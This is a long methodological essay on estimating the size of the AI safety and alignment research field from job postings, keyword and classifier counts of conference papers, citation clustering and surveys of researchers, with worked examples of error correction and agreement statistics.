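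Job titles alone are not enough to count the people working on AI alignment. Anthropic names some safety jobs after the specific harm they address. A spokesperson told Axios that this was necessary to recruit the right candidates (*Help wanted*, 2026). One example, in Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026), was a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. A search for "safety" or "alignment" in titles would miss that job, which belongs in a count of the safety workforce but not of alignment researchers. It would also miss alignment researchers with the title "member of technical staff".

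Searching the full text of postings finds more of these jobs, but also many that don't belong. Marketing Brew describes openings at OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere for communications staff to shape the public message about responsible AI. Their job descriptions are likely to contain the same words as a safety researcher's. If a company's standard introduction mentions safe AI, a text search may also select its accounting vacancies.

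Broad categories cause similar problems. *What frontier AI labs are actually building* (2026), an anonymous analysis of job pages from May 2026, puts 18 of Anthropic's vacancies under "Safety & Alignment". The number rises to 91 if trust and safety, legal and compliance roles are included. The analysis is too thinly documented to rely on for either number, but it shows how much the choice of category can matter.

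A classifier that uses the job duties, like CSET's, should do better than a keyword search. Nobody appears to have published one for alignment jobs, and it would be hard to build because those jobs are rare. If 1% of CSET's 331,445 postings were for alignment work, there would be about 3,300 to find. A classifier that found all of them but wrongly selected 1% of the others would return about 6,600 postings, half of them wrong. A small team could read those 6,600 and remove the mistakes in a few weeks.

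## Counting papers by keyword and by classifier

Several groups have built classifiers for research papers, which are easier to collect than job postings and usually come with an abstract. Their estimates of safety's share of AI research range from 2% to 8%, mostly because they counted different years, publications and kinds of safety work. Estimating the number of people from these paper counts requires further assumptions.

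### From a body of papers to a count

A full count has four steps. The researcher chooses a corpus, which is the body of papers to search, and keeps the papers that contain certain keywords. A language model then classifies each remaining paper, based on its title and abstract, as fitting a written definition or not. People check a sample of these decisions by hand.

Roytburg and Miller (2025) took all four steps in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. To measure how often safety researchers and ethics researchers write papers together, they had to find both groups. Their corpus was 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. From survey articles they compiled 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". At least one keyword matched in 11,831 papers. They then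 used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

To separate the two fields, Roytburg and Miller went back to the keywords. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords, 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords and 609 that matched both. This is a crude way to sort papers, because "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper that uses the longer phrase contains a keyword from each.

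The model rejected 46% of the papers the keywords had selected. It rejected 65% of the matches from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, but only 2% of those from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A keyword list that works well on one source can therefore be unreliable on another.

### Why keywords fail in both directions

A search for "alignment" also finds biology papers about aligning protein sequences and imaging papers about aligning two pictures of the same scene. Silva (2026) rejected keyword matching for this reason in *Whose Safety?*, and pointed out that "bias" can mean a statistical property as well as a social harm. Some terms on Roytburg and Miller's safety list have the same problem. "Validation" is a routine step in building almost any model, and "phase transitions" is also a physics term.

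Longer phrases find fewer irrelevant papers but miss more relevant ones. Roytburg and Miller's list contains "AI alignment research" but not "alignment" alone, so a paper about aligning language models with people's preferences is found only if it matches another term, such as "human feedback". A paper on how a network internally represents a false statement might use none of the words "safety", "alignment", "honesty" or "interpretability" in its abstract.

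Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, 75 each on safety, ethics and neither. The safety keywords matched 90.7% of the safety papers and 41.3% of the others. The real recall is probably lower, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords and so were more likely than most to contain them. The 41.3% rate can't apply to the whole corpus, because the keywords would then have matched more than 40,000 papers instead of 11,831. Some of the false matches in the test may have been ethics papers that shared vocabulary with safety research.

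A researcher can avoid losing papers at the keyword stage by having the language model read every paper. A public tracker that appeared in 2026 did this for 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Silva also used no keywords, but cut the cost by about 81% by screening all the papers with a cheap first pass and using a much longer prompt only on the candidates.

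ETO took a middle course, and trained its classifier in much the same way as CSET did for job postings. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its staff labelled 2,806 papers by hand and wrote 83 labelling rules. Of these, 69 looked for keywords, text patterns or publication dates, and the other 14 used groups of papers with similar wording. Such a classifier can select a paper that contains none of the original keywords if the rest of its wording resembles that of safety papers. (Another way around the vocabulary problem is to group papers by what they cite.)

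### Four counts of the safety literature

| Count | Papers searched | What "safety" covers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | About 1.85 million AI articles, 2019–2024 | Broad, including robustness, explainability and bias | About 56,000 | About 3% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Broad technical safety, with bias counted as ethics | 2,874, leaving out mixed papers | 2.8% |
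| 2026 conference tracker | 55,794 papers from 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | Advanced AI and misalignment | 2,328 | 4.2% overall, from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva | 69,290 papers from 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | Advanced AI, misalignment and catastrophic misuse | 2,182 | 3.1% overall, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 |

People still quote ETO's older estimate, from *The state of global AI safety research*, that about 30,000 AI safety articles appeared from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. ETO's later *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023, again about 2%.

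The current figures cover 2019 to 2024, as ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains. The Research Almanac is ETO's public dashboard, and its country tables are enough to work out the totals. In ETO's *AI safety* page, American authors have 11,829 safety articles, which is 21% of the world total:

11,829 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 56,000

The ETO table for AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles by Chinese authors, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million articles overall. The American row implies about 1.87 million. Safety is therefore about 3% of AI research, though the exact figure could be from 2.9% to 3.2% because ETO rounds its percentages.

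The change from 2% to 3% is not a reliable measure of growth. ETO reported that 30% of the 45,000 articles in the previous edition had American authors, which is about 13,500 articles. The new edition has only 11,829 articles with American authors, even though it dropped 2018 and added 2024, when far more people were publishing on safety. That total could hardly have fallen unless the underlying data had changed, and ETO says it has improved its records of authors' affiliations. The yearly figures within one edition are a better measure of the trend.

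### Why the results differ

The years each count covers matter most. The tracker's 8.3% is for 2026 alone, whereas ETO's 3% is an average over 2019 to 2024. For those same six years, the tracker counted 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%, which is lower than ETO's share. Silva's share for 2020 to 2024 is 1.8%. Roytburg and Miller's average also leans towards earlier years, because they did not yet have the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML.

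When the counts cover the same years, much of the remaining difference comes from how they define AI safety. ETO includes work on making an image classifier robust to noisy pictures and on removing bias from a credit-scoring system. Silva classes the first as reliability and the second as ethics, and reserves safety for work on highly capable systems. Silva argues that AI safety neglects harm to Black people, and deliberately uses the narrow definition because AI companies apply it when they decide which risks require action.

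Two counts can also reach similar totals by selecting different papers. Roytburg and Miller's safety share is 2.8% and Silva's is 3.1%. Silva matched the two collections by title and found 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller's model had classed as safety. Silva's first pass classed only 27.3% of these as safety, 31% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning, and most of the rest as ethics. Some of the papers in the general group used safety vocabulary in another sense, such as "conservative" reinforcement learning, which keeps a system close to the behaviour in its training data. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where Silva's model also classed 81.1% of the papers as ethics.

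The choice of corpus also affects the safety share. ETO's 1.85 million articles come from journals, conferences and preprint servers worldwide, and according to ETO about a tenth of them apply AI to medicine. Few people who use AI to read scans submit their work to ICLR. ETO's corpus therefore includes much applied research that lowers the safety share, whereas the other three counts cover conferences where people present new methods. In ETO's tables, safety makes up 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors. ETO covers only articles in English and warns that its data on Chinese research are incomplete, so the 1.5% figure does not describe everything that Chinese researchers publish.

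The tracker and Silva agree closely, giving 1.5% each for 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they searched almost exactly the same papers for the three conferences that both cover. They also sorted those papers into nearly the same four classes, using two versions of the same model, DeepSeek Flash. If that model tends to misclassify a certain kind of paper as safety research, both counts probably contain that error.

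### What the growth consists of

The increase since 2023 is too large to be the result of labelling errors. Silva's count went from 160 papers in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, while the number of accepted papers less than doubled. Growth since 2019 is harder to measure, because the tracker found only 9 safety papers that year. Its creators say safety's share rose roughly 25-fold. If three of the nine were mislabelled, the rise would be 38-fold, and if the model had missed three, it would be 19-fold.

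Part of the growth also comes from a rule in the definition. Silva counts research on resisting adversarial inputs as safety when it concerns language models, but as reliability when it concerns narrow vision models. A researcher who defended image classifiers against manipulated pictures in 2020 and chatbots against manipulated prompts in 2025 would have moved into the safety count without changing the problem they work on. Many machine learning researchers have switched to language models since 2020, so this rule alone would have raised the safety share.

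The mix of topics is consistent with that. In Silva's data, research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while the categories for attacking, constraining and testing them rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the most theoretical category, fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the rest of the field grew, even though its own count rose from about 6 papers to about 8.

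Only some of these papers are about alignment. Silva's categories for alignment training, scalable oversight, agent foundations, scheming and deception, and model organisms contain 565 papers, or 26% of the safety papers and 0.8% of the whole corpus. Adding all 761 interpretability papers would bring the total to 1,326, or 61% of the safety papers, but many interpretability papers explain how models work without looking for misalignment. The same five categories contain 687 of the tracker's 2,328 papers, or 30%. The share of papers on "AI safety" is therefore roughly three or four times the share on alignment in a strict sense.

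### Errors when few papers are relevant

As with job postings, even a very accurate classifier can give a misleading total when few of the items are relevant. Take 20,000 papers, of which 6%, or 1,200, are truly about safety. The classifier has 90% recall, so it finds 1,080 of them. It also wrongly selects 2% of the other 18,800 papers, which adds 376. The researcher reports 1,456 safety papers:

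1,456 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 7.3%

That is about a fifth too high, and a quarter of the selected papers do not belong. The error is much worse when safety papers are rarer, as they were in 2020:

| True safety share | Safety papers found | Other papers wrongly selected | Reported total | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (100 papers) | 90 | 398 | 488 | 2.4% |
| 6% (1,200 papers) | 1,080 | 376 | 1,456 | 7.3% |

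The true share grew twelvefold, but the reported share only tripled. False positives make a small field look larger than it is, and they also make its growth look slower. If the researcher knows both error rates, the correction is simple:

true share = (reported share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For the larger field this gives (7.28% − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%) = 6%.

Silva selected only 34 of 6,946 conference papers in 2020, so even if every selection was wrong, the false-positive rate that year was at most about 0.5%. At that rate, fewer than 100 of the 1,282 safety papers in 2025 would be mistakes. The rate may have risen since, because far more papers in 2025 were borderline, such as those that use "alignment" methods only to make a chatbot's answers more popular with users.

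ETO's classifier is harder to assess because, like CSET's, it was tested on an unrepresentative sample. ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Its other published scores imply that about 31% of the test papers were about safety, ten times the share in the full corpus, and that the false-positive rate in the test was about 13%. That rate must be far too high for AI articles in general. If the real rate were 1%, about 18,000 of the 56,000 articles would be mistakes. The classifier would also have missed a fifth of the real safety papers, which partly offsets those mistakes, and the corrected share would be about 2.6%.

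### How well people agree

Every one of these error rates treats some person's label as the truth, and people disagree about what is safety research. ETO had a second group of researchers label 256 papers independently, using the same definition, and the two sets of labels agreed on 75%. A good part of that would happen by luck. If both groups had labelled 31% of the papers as safety at random, they would have agreed on 57%. Cohen's kappa is a measure that removes this chance agreement:

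kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

On these assumptions, agreement corrected for chance is (0.75 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.42, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A classifier can't be much more precise than the definition it applies, so ETO is right to call its numbers estimates.

Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 between two people who checked 120 of the language model's decisions. But the two agreed on 111 of the 120 papers, which is 0.925, so the reported figure is the raw agreement rate and the true kappa must be lower. All 120 papers had also passed the keyword filter, so the check doesn't cover papers the filter missed.

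Silva ran a second model, Gemma 4, on samples of the papers. The two models agreed 98% of the time (kappa 0.89) on whether to keep a paper as a safety or ethics candidate. They agreed much less (kappa 0.46) on whether safety or ethics was a central enough concern for the paper to count. This second decision removed 990 of the 3,172 safety candidates. Without it, the overall safety share would have been 4.6% instead of 3.1%.

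One of Silva's authors then labelled the papers on which the models disagreed. This person sided with the study's own model in 29 of the 34 disagreements about whether the concern was central. They sided with Gemma in 18 of the 30 disagreements about whether to keep a paper at all, and in each of those 18 the study had kept a paper that it should have dropped. The first pass was meant to err in that direction, since the second could still remove the paper. Silva acknowledges that nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistake they shared would go unnoticed. A better test would be to have people read a few hundred random papers that the classifier had rejected and count how many are about safety.

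### Who is behind the safety papers

The tracker's creators also looked for links between safety papers and organisations known for safety work. They searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes, AI companies and funders, and had a language model check whether each name was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. They could retrieve the full text of 954 of the 999 safety papers from 2026. Only 150 of these, or 16%, were linked to a tracked organisation or funder.

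The share used to be higher. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had such a connection, which implies about a third for the years before 2026. The number of connected papers has grown, but the number of other papers has grown much faster. Google DeepMind had authors on 107 papers over the whole period, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Open Philanthropy was credited in 120 papers, and the next most common philanthropic funder in 10.

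The 150 is a lower bound. The list of organisations was incomplete, the search covered only part of each paper, and the tracker's creators estimate that they missed around 10% of affiliations. Correcting for the missed affiliations would raise the total to about 167, or 17%, which would hardly change the result. The 2026 data also lack NeurIPS papers because the conference takes place at the end of the year.

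The choice of conferences is a more serious limitation. Safety organisations put much of their work into preprints, workshop papers, reports and forum posts, none of which the tracker covers. It found only 9 papers on control and 5 on model organisms in eight years, though both are active subjects at those organisations. The 16% therefore understates their share of all safety research. The tracker's creators also did not score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, because they found that language models judge this poorly. As a result, the other 84% includes papers on narrow technical problems that a specialist institute might not consider safety research.

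Even so, a list of organisations like McAleese's would miss the employers of most people who publish safety papers at these conferences. Many of those people may have written only one safety paper. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, which covers ethics as well as safety, 78% of authors appear on only one paper.

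## Marking out the field by citations

Citations can connect papers that a keyword search would miss. If a paper cites ten others on deception in AI models, it probably belongs with them, whatever terms it uses.

To use these connections, a researcher usually chooses a few foundational papers, called seeds, collects the papers that citations link to them, and sets a threshold for how strong the link must be. Alternatively, an algorithm can divide the whole literature into clusters of closely linked papers, and the researcher decides which clusters belong to the field. Either way, the researcher then counts the people who wrote the selected papers.

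### Three kinds of link

*A principled methodology for comparing relatedness measures for clustering publications* (Waltman, Boyack and colleagues, 2019) defines three kinds of link between two papers, i and j. In the table, c(i,j) is 1 if paper i cites paper j and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over every other paper k.

| Link | Meaning | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | One paper cites the other | The larger of c(i,j) and c(j,i) |
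| Co-citation | Later papers cite both | Σ c(k,i) × c(k,j) |
| Bibliographic coupling | Both papers cite the same works | Σ c(i,k) × c(j,k) |

These rules can select completely different papers. Take an invented network of six, with paper D as the seed:

| Paper | Year | Subject | Cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2005 | Statistics of paired comparisons | None of the six |
| B | 2012 | Ranking chess players | A |
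| C | 2016 | Debate between AI systems | None of the six |
| D (seed) | 2017 | Training AI from human feedback | A |
| E | 2020 | Predicting football results | B |
| F | 2024 | Supervising AI on hard tasks | C and D |

- Direct citation selects A, which D cites, and F, which cites D.
- Co-citation selects C, because F cites both C and D.
- Bibliographic coupling selects B, because B and D both cite A.

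Only C, D and F are about alignment, so each rule misses at least one alignment paper. Coupling finds only the paper on chess. Real reference lists are much longer, and a researcher who required several shared references would probably exclude B.

Before F appeared in 2024, co-citation would have selected nothing, although C and D had both existed since 2017. It still can't select F, because nobody has cited F yet. Coupling avoids this delay because a paper has its reference list from the day it comes out.

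Which kind of link works best depends on the test. Klavans and Boyack (2015), in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy*, took papers with at least 100 references, checked how well each method kept those references together, and found that direct citation did best. Waltman, Boyack and colleagues instead checked whether papers in a cluster had similar wording, and found that coupling did better than direct citation and co-citation. They tested this on cell biology, condensed matter physics and economics, so the result may not hold for AI.

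### How large a cluster should be

A clustering algorithm also needs a setting for how finely to divide the literature. In the method that Waltman and colleagues use, every pair of papers in the same cluster adds the strength of its link to a total score, minus a fixed penalty. The algorithm looks for the division with the highest score. With direct citation, the six papers divide like this:

| Penalty per pair | Best division | Score |
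|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | All six together | 5 − (15 × 0.05) = 4.25 |
| 0.2 | C, D, F and A, B, E | 4 − (6 × 0.2) = 2.8 |
| 0.4 | C, F and A, D and B, E | 3 − (3 × 0.4) = 1.8 |

The middle setting separates alignment from statistics perfectly. The highest setting groups the seed with a statistics paper, and the lowest groups football with alignment. In a real literature nobody knows the right division beforehand, so the size of the field partly depends on a number the researcher picks.

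### Growing a field from seeds

Researchers who start from seeds often repeat the search, following the links of each paper they have just added. In the example, following direct citations from D adds A and F, then B and C, and then E, the football paper. *SotA Lens* (2026), which describes a tool for literature reviews, warns that each further step makes the search more likely to drift into general background work.

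Following citations even one step can bring in far too many works. A reader of the forum post *What holds AI safety together* pointed out that about 5,000 works cite "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper that helped turn worries about advanced AI into technical research problems. Many of them probably mention it only in an introduction.

Finding the relevant papers among those that cite a seed paper can take a lot of reading. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) chose four seed papers with over 1,000 citations each and collected 576 papers on "value alignment" that cite them. They discarded papers that used the term only in passing and kept 94, or 16%. This share is only a rough measure of the search's precision, because limited time also affected how many papers they kept.

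All four seeds come from the line of work that led to training language models from human feedback. They suited a study of how alignment researchers treat human values, but a headcount based on them would miss researchers in theory or interpretability who had no reason to cite them. Choosing highly cited seeds also favours older lines of research. One way to check whether the total depends too much on one person's choice of papers is to repeat the search without each seed in turn and see if the total changes a lot.

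The threshold should depend on the length of the reference list. Suppose a paper on supervising AI has 40 references, 12 of them (30%) to papers already in the field, and a paper on making chatbots faster has 60, with 3 (5%) to the same field. Requiring three such references would include both papers, while requiring 10% of the list would include only the one on supervision.

### CSET's eight clusters

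In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used CSET's Map of Science, which then grouped papers by citations alone, to look for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, an AI system learns its goal from people instead of having it specified directly.

They did not start from seed papers. What they call "foundational papers" are the most-cited papers in the clusters they ended up with. They took keywords from three overviews of safety research and the papers cited there, and then narrowed down the clusters in three steps:

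1. They listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI.
2. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and removed those on other subjects, such as spelling correction and health records. This left 13.
3. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and kept the 8 in which at least 40% of papers seemed relevant.

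Keywords only had to lead them to a cluster, so it could qualify even if 95% of its papers used none of the listed terms. The eight clusters held 15,197 papers. Multiplying the size of each cluster by its estimated share of relevant papers gives a rough count of the safety papers among them:

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | About 5,650 |
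| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | About 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | About 2,550–2,900 |
| **Total** | **8** | **15,197** | **About 12,400–12,750** |

The ranges reflect the study's two different relevance estimates for each of two reward-learning clusters. For one of these clusters, the study gives 81% in one place and 56% in another.

Choosing 40% as the threshold made little difference, though the number looks arbitrary. None of the 13 clusters had an estimated share between 28% and 56%, so any threshold in that gap would have kept the same eight. The five rejected clusters contained only about 530 relevant papers in total.

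The rule that half of a cluster's papers must be about AI mattered more. It excluded the cluster containing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", one of the field's best-known papers, because many of the other works in the cluster were not technical and included philosophy and futurism. Toner and Acharya noticed this cluster and described it in an appendix. About 41% of its 1,268 papers seemed relevant, so it would have narrowly passed the final test.

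Very little of what Toner and Acharya did find was alignment research in a strict sense. The largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, was almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as photographs altered to fool an image classifier. Reward learning is closest to alignment, but its most-cited paper was a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations. Toner and Acharya thought much of the reward learning work was meant to make robots more responsive to individual users, and were unsure how well the category fitted AI safety.

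They concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research, since the clusters of mostly AI papers held over 1.9 million papers in total. They also warned that their clusters were not a comprehensive sample. Relevant papers were probably scattered through other clusters, including reward-learning papers in clusters on ordinary reinforcement learning. ETO's later figure of 2% covered more kinds of safety research and came from a classifier that could select individual papers regardless of cluster.

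### The map since 2022

The count of 15,197 papers can't be updated by looking up the same clusters, because a major revision of the map replaced them before the study came out. In 2025 ETO, a CSET project, also changed the method, because citations alone had sometimes grouped articles on very different subjects. The map now combines citations with similarity of wording, and its nearly 92,000 clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the old ones.

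The new map is still slow to reflect new research. According to ETO's *Research Cluster Dataset*, papers less than 1,000 days old do not affect where the clusters form. The algorithm adds them afterwards to the existing cluster they are most strongly connected to. ETO last rebuilt the clusters in 2025, so their boundaries reflect research published up to about autumn 2022. Yet 93% of the safety papers in Silva's collection are from 2023 or later. A line of research that started in 2023 could not have formed its own cluster, however many papers it has produced since.

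Nobody appears to have repeated Toner and Acharya's study on the new map. More recent maps of the field mostly use other links. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh grouped terms that appear in the same abstracts, and Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers together. They avoided citations because a citation is an ambiguous sign of whether one researcher engages with another's work. (*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* nevertheless describes their result as a finding about citations.)

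*What holds AI safety together* also maps co-authorship. It was written by social science PhD students, who assembled 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their selection against four expert reading lists. The papers have 1,815 authors, three times McAleese's 604 technical FTE. But that figure includes people who contributed to a single paper or have since left the field, so it is not a count of people working on safety today. The selection is also far from complete. One reader estimated that adding the papers listed by several training programmes and research groups would bring it to 400 or 500.

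### Clusters that don't match the topic

Haunschild, Schier and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmically generated subject categories based on citation relations*, tested a citation cluster of 1,739 papers labelled "overall water splitting", a way of producing hydrogen. Two chemists independently read a random sample of 123 papers and agreed that 57, or 46%, were on the topic. A careful keyword search found 1,692 papers on water splitting, but only 41% of these were in the cluster. The rest were spread over 247 other clusters.

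The cluster was almost exactly the right size, but about half of its papers were on other topics, and it missed most of the papers it should have contained. The keyword search did much better in this test, finding 53 of the 57 relevant papers in the sample and none of the 48 that both chemists had rejected. But water splitting has a more distinctive vocabulary than alignment.

One reason for such errors is that most maps put each paper in a single cluster. A paper on teaching robots from human feedback belongs to both robotics and alignment, but such a map places it in only one. *Which topics are best represented by science maps?* (Bascur, Verberne and colleagues, 2024) studied 2.9 million biomedical papers and found that diseases formed clear clusters, while topics in information science were among the least clearly clustered.

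Alignment is getting harder to separate from the rest of machine learning. *A genealogy of AI safety* counted preprints by keyword and found 25 on training from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, when the technique was already standard practice. Someone who cites an early paper on it today may just be explaining how they trained a chatbot.

### Posts and company reports

Citation indexes are built from scholarly articles, but many alignment researchers publish on forums or company websites. If an index leaves out a forum post, a citation search can't find the author through that post. The search may also miss the connection between two papers that both cite it. Citation searches are therefore particularly likely to miss small groups and independent researchers who rarely write formal papers.

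Indexes also miss links between ordinary papers. For a review of research on extracting information from tables, *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) compared several sources of citations among the same 181 works. Together, the sources gave 999 links. Semantic Scholar, a free index, had 809 of its own, while OpenAlex, also free, had only 109. Relying on OpenAlex would have made the field look far more fragmented. Anyone using citations to mark out alignment should therefore compare at least two indexes and add important posts and reports by hand.

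### Starting from keywords

People who study scientific publishing faced similar problems with nanotechnology, which was new, crossed several disciplines and had an unreliable vocabulary. *Coping with the delineation of emerging fields* (Muñoz-Écija, Vargas-Quesada and Chinchilla Rodríguez, 2019) explains that searching for words that begin with "nano" misses papers on graphene that never use the prefix. A common solution is a hybrid method, which uses a keyword search to find a core of papers and then follows citations to find the rest.

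Muñoz-Écija and colleagues also tried using clusters to clean up a keyword search for nanotechnology papers. The search found just over a million papers in 3,433 clusters. They kept only the clusters in which at least 60% of papers matched the search, which left 35 clusters with 332,739 papers. This dropped at least two thirds of the papers the search had found. Some of these were presumably false matches, but others must have been nanotechnology papers in clusters mainly about something else. Toner and Acharya's 5% threshold kept many more clusters of doubtful relevance, so they had to read samples to decide which ones belonged.

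For alignment, a good hybrid would start with a core of papers that match narrow phrases such as "scalable oversight" and that a person has checked. The next candidates would be papers that cite the core papers, are cited by them, or share references with them. A language model could read each candidate and include it only if it met the written definition used for the core. The search could still miss any group of researchers with no citation links to the core.

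## Asking people what they work on

Papers and job titles rarely show how people divide their working week, why they picked a project or what unpublished work they do, so one usually has to ask them. For example, a researcher at an AI company who wrote a paper on oversight in 2024 may have worked on it full time ever since without publishing, or may have moved to another subject. Asking the researcher a single question could settle which is true, while a literature search could not.

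*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) asked thousands of people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server, "to what extent does your job involve AI?" About 75% answered "mostly", 20% "somewhat" and 5% "slightly", while 32 people answered "not at all". A count of authors would have included all of them equally.

Asking about alignment is harder because people may also see the same work as something else. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers, who generally disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. A form that made respondents choose one would misclassify anyone who does both. A better form would describe the work in plain terms, ask what percentage of the past month's working time went to it, and include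 a separate line for work that also makes models more capable.

### Surveys that come close

Nobody appears to have asked a well-defined group of AI researchers what they work on. The closest surveys asked mainly about opinions, and none set out to measure the size of the field. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains the methods of a 2023 survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. *Existential risk from AI survey results* covers a small 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk. In *What is the alignment community thinking*, CaML, a group working on compassion in AI systems, reports opinion polls it ran in 2026.

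| Survey | Whom it could reach | Invited | Replies | What it asked about work or interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | Authors of AI preprints from 2020 to early 2024 | 99,516 | 5,318 completed | "To what extent does your job involve AI?" |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | About 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | How much thought they had given to "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines" |
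| *Existential risk from AI survey results*, 2021 | Six organisations, and people who had recently left OpenAI | About 117 | 44 (38%) | A box to tick: "I'm doing (or have done) a lot of technical AI safety research" |
| AE Studio, 2024 | Readers of two forums | Unknown | About 125 | Role, funding and experience in alignment |
| CaML, 2026 | 14 chosen researchers, and visitors to a forum | Unknown | 14, and about 96 votes per forum poll | Opinions only |

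Every survey depends on its sampling frame, the list from which it draws respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they compiled one from 43,325 papers with 165,226 authors and invited about 60% of those authors, chosen at random. People who work on alignment without publishing could not be invited, although a survey should be best at finding them.

Inviting people through known organisations, as the 2021 survey did, misses the same people that an organisation list misses. Forum posts reach only people who read the forums. None of AE Studio's respondents named Google DeepMind as their employer, although McAleese's 2025 list has 30 FTE there. Nobody named it in the 2021 survey either, even though the invitation was sent there. However, 17 of that survey's 44 respondents gave no employer.

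Both current and former researchers can tick a box for people who are doing "or have done" a lot of safety research, so counting the ticks doesn't show how many people were working on safety on any given date.

A survey's response rate depends on who counts as a respondent. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which includes everyone who started their survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the 4,260 people in the final analysis were 4.3% of those invited. AI Impacts uses roughly the 4.3% figure when it compares the survey unfavourably with its own.

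### Who answers

A low response rate can skew a survey's results if the people who reply differ from those who don't. In a survey about AI risk they probably will, because safety researchers care more about the subject. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers were more likely than others to take its survey, even though the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and most respondents were paid. A few people wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited.

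To show that such people could not have driven its results, AI Impacts looked for an upper limit on their share. It found that 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, an option that the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". Applied to the 20,000 people contacted, that share would be about 2,060 people. If people with this interest replied twice as often as everyone else, each of their answers should count half. Of every 1,000 respondents, 103 had the interest and 897 did not, so the corrected share is

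51.5 ÷ (51.5 + 897) ≈ 5.4%

or about 1,090 people.

Neither number is an estimate of how many people work on alignment. Many researchers may follow the debate about superintelligence in their spare time. Someone who trains commercial models from human feedback may hardly think about superintelligence, but would still count as an alignment researcher under a definition based on the aim of the work. The 10.3% is a reasonable ceiling only for people who publish at the six venues and whose main professional concern is existential risk.

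When anyone can answer a survey, the channel used to advertise it can shape the sample even more. In the comments on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, an organiser of one such survey estimated from the timing of the replies that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. CaML chose its panel directly, and a reader pointed out that about 5 of the 14 "alignment" researchers worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience. CaML agreed that the panel was not typical. Its 15 forum polls drew 1,444 votes, but one person could vote in all of them, so anywhere from about 100 to 1,444 people could have voted.

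It is harder to tell how experienced AE Studio's respondents were. One reader gave up on the questionnaire because it was too long, and expected that those who finished it were mostly junior people who valued their time less. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. The sample also had almost nine men for every woman. The training programme MATS reported a ratio of 12 to 1 among its mentors and 4 to 1 among its participants that winter, so by this measure AE Studio's respondents were more like the mentors. This is weak evidence against the idea that nearly all of them were newcomers.

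The number of alignment researchers among the 125 depends on who qualifies as one. AE Studio offered to donate $40 for each eligible respondent and defined eligible researchers as "currently-grant-funded". Its list of donations accounts for 93 people. Taken literally, that definition would exclude salaried researchers at AI companies, whom most counts would include.

Another option is to ask a well-informed person for the total. Todd estimated "thousands" of people "from knowing the orgs in the field". This estimate doesn't depend on who replies to a survey, but it probably misses the same people as a written list of organisations would.

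### Labels that people choose

People also describe their work in online profiles, without being surveyed. For example, McAleese's count of Google Scholar profiles that list "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. Counting such labels is like running a survey, except that there are no invitations and no response rate.

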